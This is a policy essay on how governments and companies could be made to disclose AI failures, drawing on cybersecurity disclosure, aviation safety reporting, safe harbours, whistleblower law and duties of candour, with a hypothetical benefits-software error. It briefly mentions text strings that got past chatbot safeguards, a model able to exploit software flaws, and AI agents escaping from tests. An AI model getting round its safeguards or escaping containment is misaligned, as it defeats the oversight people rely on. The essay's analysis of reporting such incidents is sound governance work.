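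Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș (2012), studying records from 11 million computers, found that attacks using a flaw could increase by up to 100,000 times after its disclosure. They also found that attackers had already been using such flaws in secret for an average of 312 days. Delaying disclosure can therefore leave users exposed to secret attacks for longer, especially if the software's maker is in no hurry to fix the flaw. Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010) estimated that disclosure made a software company about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

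Whether the finder of a flaw should publish it immediately can depend on how often criminals already exploit it. Suppose a fix takes 30 days if the flaw stays secret and 15 days if the finder publishes at once, but publication leads to 5,000 attacks a day until the fix is ready. Immediate publication then results in 75,000 attacks. If only a few criminals know of the flaw and they make 100 attacks a day, waiting results in 3,000. If criminals already make 4,000 attacks a day, waiting results in 120,000, and the finder should publish.

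Finders usually deal with this by setting a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives a maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, or only seven if attackers are already using it. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team normally waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. In 2025 it also began a trial of announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw to the maker, which product is affected and when the deadline expires, without giving technical details.

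Coordinated disclosure is the strongest case for thinking that delaying publicity need not reduce candour. The finder of a flaw immediately tells the maker, the one organisation that can repair it, and the maker cannot postpone publication indefinitely. Similarly, the SEC's rule lets a company delay its filing if the US Attorney General finds that publication would seriously threaten national security or public safety, as happened twice in 2024 before AT&T disclosed the theft of customers' call records. In both systems, the organisation that publication would embarrass does not control the delay.

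### Why investigators leave things unwritten

Lawyers often discourage companies from recording what went wrong. Legal privilege lets a client withhold certain communications with a lawyer, and work done to prepare for a lawsuit, from the other side. After a breach, a company's lawyers often hire the technical investigators themselves, hoping that privilege will cover the findings. Courts do not always accept this. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give a report on its breach to customers who were suing it, partly because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit.

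For *Lessons Lost* (2023), Daniel Woods and colleagues interviewed 69 experts about how companies respond to cyberattacks. Insurers commonly appoint the lawyers who direct the investigation. These lawyers often advise investigators not to write down recommended repairs or produce a formal report, and they restrict access to any documents that exist. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Woods, found that this secrecy makes it harder for the company to prevent the next attack and keeps insurers from learning which precautions work. The interviews cannot show how often each practice occurs, but they reveal a motive for silence that would exist even if no government had made public trust a goal.

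Insurers could push for more detailed reports. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) proposes that AI insurers encourage or require a structured technical report before they settle a major claim. Trout works for a company that specialises in insuring AI and would benefit from the data, but the proposal addresses a real problem. It would work better if the law kept such reports out of lawsuits, since policyholders' lawyers would otherwise still have a reason to keep detail out of them.

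### What fits AI

Breach notices would suit the benefits ministry. It has the names and addresses of all 1,200 claimants, who could appeal if they knew why they had lost their money. California's breach law requires notice even without proof that anyone has misused the data, whereas its AI law mostly requires disclosure only after death or injury. Notices would work less well for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because the developer may not know who followed the advice.

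The staged reports under NIS2 suit AI failures for a similar reason. The ministry could report within a day that its software was refusing valid claims, long before it knew why. Trout and colleagues instead recommend mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents, modeled on the SEC's cyber rules. That might produce quick reports, but companies would again decide for themselves which incidents were serious enough to disclose. So far, they have named very few AI incidents in their securities filings.

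Coordinated disclosure fits AI flaws that an attacker could exploit, such as a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, but the practice needs some changes. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of text that got past the safeguards of several companies' chatbots, so they had more than one developer to warn. A developer may also be unable to remove such a weakness completely, so there is no clear point when publication becomes safe. Independent evaluators of AI models also need legal protection, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends.

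AI may also shorten the time that disclosure of flaws in ordinary software can safely be delayed. Trout and colleagues describe Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026 that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. As more people get such tools, a criminal becomes more likely to discover a reported flaw during the 90 days before it is disclosed.

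The comparison with cybersecurity is weakest on exposure. Stolen data turn up for sale, banks notice fraud, and hackers sometimes publicise an attack to put pressure on the victim. In November 2023 a criminal group complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a company it had hacked, had failed to disclose the attack. No such group has an interest in revealing that a ministry's software misreads irregular earnings, and each claimant sees only their own refusal. Many AI errors are probably less likely to be exposed than breaches, so fear of exposure will do less to keep officials honest about them.

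The security argument for delay does not apply to the ministry's error either. No attacker could exploit the news that 1,200 families were wrongly refused, and the families cannot appeal until they know about the error.

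## Reporting rules that protect disclosure from trust goals

A government could keep its trust goal and still make it worthwhile for officials to admit failures. Suppose that, in the benefits ministry's formula, each point of its trust score has a weight of 2 and the chance of exposure is 10%. The ministry then loses 4 on average by hiding the 1,200 wrong refusals and 7 by disclosing them, so it hides them. The table shows how large a single change would have to be before the ministry did better by disclosing.

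| Measure | What it changes | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports to a separate body | Trust points lost by reporting | From 4 to 2.5 or fewer |
| Safe harbour | Penalties for those who report | No change is enough |
| Whistleblowers, investigators and better records | Chance of exposure | From 10% to 17.5% |
| Duty of candour | Penalty after exposure | From 20 to 50 |
| A different goal | Weight on the trust score | From 2 to 1 |

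A safe harbour doesn't help in this case because the ministry is worried about its score and faces no fine for admitting a failure. It could still persuade a company to disclose if the company expects penalties or lawsuits for doing so.

### Reports to a body with nothing to protect

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew narrowly avoided hitting a mountain on the way into Dulles airport, near Washington. The pilots told their company, but NASA (2021) notes that there was no way to share the warning with other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA flight crashed on the same approach, killing all 92 people on board.

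The FAA set up a reporting programme the following May. Pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which studies aviation but does not regulate airlines, took over collecting the reports in April 1976. The FAA still funds the programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and grants immunity to people who use it.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the Aviation Safety Reporting System handles a report. Suppose a pilot almost taxis onto closed pavement in the rain because the painted X on it is hard to see, and reports this online. Two analysts, typically former pilots, controllers or mechanics, read the report within five working days. If the danger looks serious, they send an alert without the pilot's name to whoever can fix it. They combine the report with any others about the same event and may phone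 the pilot with questions. They then return the part of the form with the pilot's name on it, which serves as proof of filing, and destroy the original. Reports the analysts select for full analysis go into a public database, and the most instructive appear in a monthly newsletter.

NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert. In 2023 it sent one about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the markings met the standards but that it would enlarge the X and move it closer to the runway.

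ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had received almost 2.07 million reports and issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. People in aviation evidently trust it enough to use it, though nobody can say how many crashes it has prevented. Reading so many reports is expensive. Linda Connell, then the system's director, told InvestigateWest that its funding had been flat since 1997. At the time, only 20% of reports were fully processed.

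The immunity is narrower than many pilots assume. FAA rules prohibit the agency from using the reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes, according to NASA (2016). If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still put the violation on the pilot's record. But it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot:

- broke the rule inadvertently;
- did not commit a crime, have an accident or show a lack of competence;
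- has had no violation found against them in the previous five years; and
- sent NASA a report within ten days.

Pilots therefore sometimes file to protect themselves. AVweb's *NASA Forms* recalls an instructor who warned colleagues that a local control tower was reporting one pilot a week, "so have your NASA forms ready". A self-interested report can be as useful as any other, but the number of reports then partly reflects how much pilots fear punishment. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution about statistics based only on how many reports ASRS receives.

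The EU combines protection with a duty to report. Under Regulation 376/2014, pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and others must report specified kinds of occurrence within 72 hours, usually to their employer. The employer has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. If the employer finds a safety risk, it must send the authority any preliminary analysis within 30 days of the original report and should normally finish the analysis within three months. People can report other hazards voluntarily.

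The regulation follows the principle of just culture. Staff should not suffer for honest mistakes in keeping with their training and experience, but they should answer for gross negligence and deliberate violations. Employers may not punish people for what they report. Unless national criminal law requires it, governments may not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach they know about only from a report.

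The European rule against retaliation would probably be more useful for AI than the American waiver, because an auditor in the benefits ministry has no licence for a regulator to suspend and has more to fear from the ministry. But the European system normally sends a mandatory report through the employer first, which would be risky if the employer had a trust score to protect. A scheme for AI could combine ASRS's separate recipient with the EU's employment protection. The recipient should be outside any department that promotes AI.

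*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries, some run by regulators and some by other agencies. Most proposals for AI incident reporting need both voluntary and mandatory systems, because a voluntary system will miss incidents that people prefer not to report, and a mandatory one will miss incidents below its reporting threshold.

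A ministry could exploit separation by reporting the mistaken refusals in confidence and then telling journalists that it could not comment while an independent body was investigating them.

### Safe harbours

GovAI recommends that governments pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports of incidents involving the most advanced AI. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* likewise suggests shielding developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, IAPS also proposes that developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith.

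Bommasani and colleagues use "safe harbour" to mean protection for outside evaluators who test a company's models. This would make failures more likely to be exposed, whereas GovAI's safe harbour would make it less damaging for a company to admit them.

Protecting developers who report failures could shield negligence. Suppose a company skips a safety test to save $5 million, and its chatbot then gives dangerous advice. If reporting the failure promptly cancels the whole fine, the company keeps the $5 million and has little reason to pay for the test next time.

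Supporters can reply that the regulator gives up little by forgiving the fine if it would probably never have discovered the failure. With a 10% chance of exposure and a fine of 20, it gives up an average penalty of 2 and learns of a failure it would otherwise miss nine times out of ten. The trade is much worse if the chance of exposure is 80%, because the regulator then gives up an average of 16 to learn of a failure it would probably have found anyway.

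The terms of a safe harbour can also exclude the worst cases. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces penalties for companies that find and disclose their own violations. A company generally has to disclose a violation within 21 days of finding it, before the agency or anyone else would have found it, and then fix it. The agency can still recover what the company saved by breaking the rule, so the company in the example would have to hand over its $5 million. A safe harbour for AI could also leave victims free to sue and let regulators act on evidence they obtained elsewhere.

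Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the EPA's policy if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, and if they had immunity for what they disclosed. This suggests that a safe harbour works best alongside a credible threat of enforcement. A government that offered AI companies leniency before it had the staff to investigate them might receive few reports.

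Another reason to be less generous to AI companies than to pilots is that the companies' managers seldom bear the harm when their chatbot fails. A pilot who makes a dangerous mistake is usually on the aircraft, so even if the FAA waives a fine, the pilot still has to fly safely to stay alive. Reducing penalties for AI companies seems more sensible than granting them full immunity.

Companies could abuse a safe harbour by filing a vague report about every odd result, so that they would be protected if one later became a scandal. Limiting protection to the facts that a report describes would discourage this and encourage companies to describe failures in the detail the regulator needs.

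### Making exposure more likely

An organisation's employees are often the first to know about a failure. California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers if their work involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people within the company. Large developers also have to provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

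Neither law would clearly protect the benefits ministry's auditor. The ministry is not a frontier developer, and misreading irregular earnings may not breach any AI rule. A law that protected anyone who reported a harmful failure in good faith, whether or not the failure was illegal, would suit such cases much better.

Money, as well as protection, seems to encourage employees to report wrongdoing. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 41% of the cases in health care, where they can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways that affect reporting. Rewards could also lead employees to delay reporting, because their share of the penalty may grow with the harm.

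Employers can get around whistleblower protection by finding another reason to dismiss someone. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such cases. It would help if the law named the bodies employees may always speak to and made employers prove that they had an unrelated reason for the dismissal.

Investigators also need records. The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, to be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, warn that this period may run out before anyone notices that an attacker has slowly compromised an AI agent. The Act also does not explicitly require the logs to show which tools an agent used or what it wrote to its memory.

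The same gap could affect ordinary errors. If the benefits software wrongly refused a claim on 1 December, a ministry that kept logs for only six months could delete the record on 1 June, and no auditor or journalist could find it after that. Officials who preferred not to know about errors could legally delete every log on the first permitted day. It would make more sense to keep logs of benefits decisions at least until the deadline for appeals had passed.

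Keeping the logs longer is risky because they contain personal data, such as claimants' earnings. The experts Pustozerova and colleagues consulted were concerned that incident reports could leak data and that attackers might target the reporting system.

GovAI wants governments to specify what data frontier developers must preserve and to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. EU rules do not require an outside investigation, and the one into the Hugging Face breach was voluntary. GovAI also calls for more reliable ways to identify whose agent did something. An organisation that finds an unknown agent in its systems could then trace it to a developer, even if the developer said nothing. The investigator should set the scope of an investigation, because a developer could try to influence the investigation by defining its scope narrowly, as Apollo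 Research accused OpenAI of doing.

Public databases that accept reports from anyone could reveal patterns that no single victim would notice. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. If only one in 50 of the wrongly refused claimants reported their refusal, the database would receive 24 similar complaints about irregular earnings, which might prompt a journalist or an ombudsman to investigate. The database would need editors, since competitors could submit false reports and a company could hide a serious complaint among hundreds of trivial ones.

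### A legal duty of candour

In 2014, after an inquiry into appalling care at Stafford Hospital, the government gave English hospitals a statutory duty of candour. It extended the duty to other health and care providers in 2015. When an unexpected incident in a patient's care causes significant harm, the provider must tell the patient or family as soon as reasonably practicable, apologise, explain what it knows and follow up in writing. A similar duty would fit the benefits case well because it is owed to the person harmed. The ministry would have to write to 1,200 claimants whether or not it told the newspapers.

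The health duty has had a disappointing record. In 2024 the government asked patients, staff and organisations how well it was working, and fewer than a quarter of respondents thought that providers complied with it correctly. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, so this is not a measure of compliance. Enforcement has also been weak. The first prosecution came only in 2020, when a court fined a Plymouth hospital trust £1,600, plus costs, for not being open with the family of a woman who had died. A fine that small is unlikely to affect whether a hospital discloses its failures, so the duty depends mostly on inspectors and professional conscience.

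The duty applies only above a threshold of harm, so staff can also avoid it by grading harm as low. A provider can formally comply by sending a standard letter of apology that explains very little.

The UK government now wants a broader duty for public authorities in general. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, or Hillsborough Law, takes its name from a 1989 crush at a football stadium that killed 97 Liverpool supporters. The police covered up their mistakes and blamed the crowd. The House of Commons approved the bill unanimously in July 2026 (Lawless, 2026, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*). It is not yet law, and on 26 November UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* page listed a House of Lords version from October as the latest text.

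Under the duty described in the Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), authorities and officials with relevant information would have to alert an inquiry, inquest or other covered investigation without waiting for a request. Once the head of the investigation gave them a direction, they would have to provide evidence, point out what was especially significant and correct any errors. They would have to do all this "without favour" to their own position. Anyone who obstructed an investigation by breaching the duty could go to prison for up to two years if they did so intentionally or, in some circumstances, recklessly.

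This protects disclosure from a trust goal much more strongly than the hospital duty does, because an individual official would risk a criminal conviction by hiding a failure for the sake of a survey score. It could also apply to suppliers. The Ministry of Justice gives the example of a company whose faulty software seriously affects the public. This happened in the Post Office scandal, when prosecutors used data from the Horizon accounting system to convict innocent branch managers.

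But the criminal duty would apply only once an investigation had begun. In May, when one auditor knew about the wrong refusals and nobody was investigating, the ministry could have stayed silent without breaching it. Officials could even have a new reason to prevent an inquiry, since it would trigger the duty of candour. According to Vaz, in *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)*, the government plans to extend the duty to some investigations by ombudsmen. That would help in the benefits case, because a claimant's complaint could be enough to start such an investigation.

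Two other parts of the bill would apply earlier. One would require each authority to have a code of ethics that covers candour. The other would make it an offence for an official to mislead the public, intentionally or recklessly, in a way the official knew or ought to have known was seriously improper. An official who described 1,200 wrong refusals as "processing delays" might risk prosecution, although courts would have to decide how misleading a euphemism must be to count as seriously improper.

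Each authority would write its own code, so the codes could vary in quality. In *The Hillsborough Bill*, Alton (2026) reports that a bereaved family hoped for one enforceable code with meaningful sanctions.

### Changing what the government measures

The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding officials for a higher trust score. A government that still wanted a survey could score how well people's trust matches the reliability of particular systems, by comparing their answers with error rates that independent auditors had measured.

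Suppose 70% of claimants trust a system that is wrong 1% of the time, and 68% trust one that is wrong 10% of the time. Average trust is 69%, but people barely distinguish the good system from the bad one. The ministry then publishes both error rates. Trust in the good system rises to 72%, and trust in the bad one falls to 45%. The average drops to 58.5%, but the gap between the two systems grows from 2 points to 27, which would be a success if the goal were calibrated trust.

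Officials could game this score too. The gap would also widen if the bad system got worse and claimants noticed, so the ministry should have to reduce errors as well. The ministry might also pick two systems that were easy to tell apart, so an auditor could choose them instead. The survey would still have to reach people who had used the systems, because most of the public would have no opinion about either.

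Another option is to score how well a body reports its failures. England's National Health Service set a precedent. For many years it published the number of safety incidents each hospital reported and advised readers that a high number often indicated a good safety culture rather than a dangerous hospital. About 70% of the incidents had caused no harm.

Allen Hutchinson and colleagues (2009) found some support for this interpretation. Hospitals that reported more incidents tended to have better staff ratings for safety culture and better risk management ratings, but their death rates were neither higher nor lower. The number of reports therefore seems to be some indication of a hospital's openness but little indication of its safety. At hospitals that reported less, falls made up a larger share of the reports, perhaps because staff reported falls, which are hard to overlook, but not subtler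 problems.

If the British or Canadian government adopted this approach for AI, a ministry whose reports doubled would not have to defend the increase to its minister. But if the government set a target for the number of reports, the benefits ministry could easily meet it by filing its single software error as 1,200 separate incidents, and would then appear to be the most open department in government.

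The ministry would be better scored on the share of failures found by independent auditors that it had already reported. If auditors found 50 failures and the ministry had reported 35 of them, it would score 70%. It could not raise this score by splitting one failure into many reports or by filing many trivial ones. It could still do so by steering auditors towards systems it had reported on, so the auditors would have to choose their own sample. Audits are also expensive, and a small country might not be able to check enough systems to get a reliable figure.

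Whichever survey a government uses, an independent statistical body should run it. If that body controls the questions and the publication date, a ministry cannot reword an awkward question or release a poor result on a busy news day. In 2012, responsibility for the survey that had supplied the police confidence score moved from the Home Office to the Office for National Statistics.

Even with an independent survey, there could still be an advantage in delaying disclosure until after the interviews if everyone knew when they took place. Interviewing people throughout the year, as the crime survey does, would remove most of that advantage, but it would not help with failures that were never disclosed.

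### Confidential reports and the public's right to know

Confidentiality encourages people to report, but it can keep information from those who need it. Its defenders can point to the two million ASRS reports. Pilots would surely not have sent many of them if their names had appeared in a newspaper or a lawsuit. A report is often the only evidence of a near miss. If one pilot loses a job because of a report, others may stop reporting, and neither the regulator nor the public will learn about their near misses.

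Supporters of openness can point to the reports of surgical stapler malfunctions that the FDA kept in an internal database, where surgeons could not see them. Confidentiality also makes it harder to check whether whoever receives the reports is doing their job. People who were harmed also have a claim to the truth, even if nobody else would learn from it.

England's hospital safety investigators have worked with this conflict since 2023. They can promise staff a "safe space", meaning the law generally prohibits investigators from disclosing what staff tell them, though the High Court can make exceptions. They publish their findings without blaming individuals. The promise may well lead nurses to speak more freely. But a bereaved family may never see a statement that would have explained a death, and some patient groups opposed the arrangement for that reason.

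There was a similar dispute over the intelligence services in the Hillsborough Law. Public Law Project's *The Hillsborough Law* (2026) reports that the government delayed the bill in January after widespread concern about an amendment on their cooperation with inquiries. Under the version that went to the Lords in July, intelligence staff would give sensitive evidence to the head of their agency, who would have to pass it on or apply for restrictions. This protects secrets, but the evidence must go through someone whose reputation may depend on it.

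Aviation avoids much of the conflict by treating near misses and accidents differently. The Aviation Safety Reporting System does not reveal the names of people who report near misses, while the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes what it finds. AI rules could do the same. A developer or ministry could report a near miss in confidence, and the recipient would publish the lesson without names. If a failure had harmed people, the organisation would have to tell them by a fixed deadline and publish what went wrong.

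Some near misses would still be hard to classify. When an AI agent escapes from a test and does no damage, the developer can reasonably ask for confidentiality, but the public has a strong interest in knowing that such escapes happen. Regularly publishing the number of such incidents at each developer would be a reasonable compromise, although a developer might have an unusually high total only because it looked harder for them.

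The benefits error is easier to classify because families lost money they were owed. The claimants need to know that the software misread their earnings and how to appeal, but not who found the error. Only one auditor knew about it in May, though, so colleagues would guess the source as soon as the letters went out. Leaving out the auditor's name would give little protection without a rule against retaliation.
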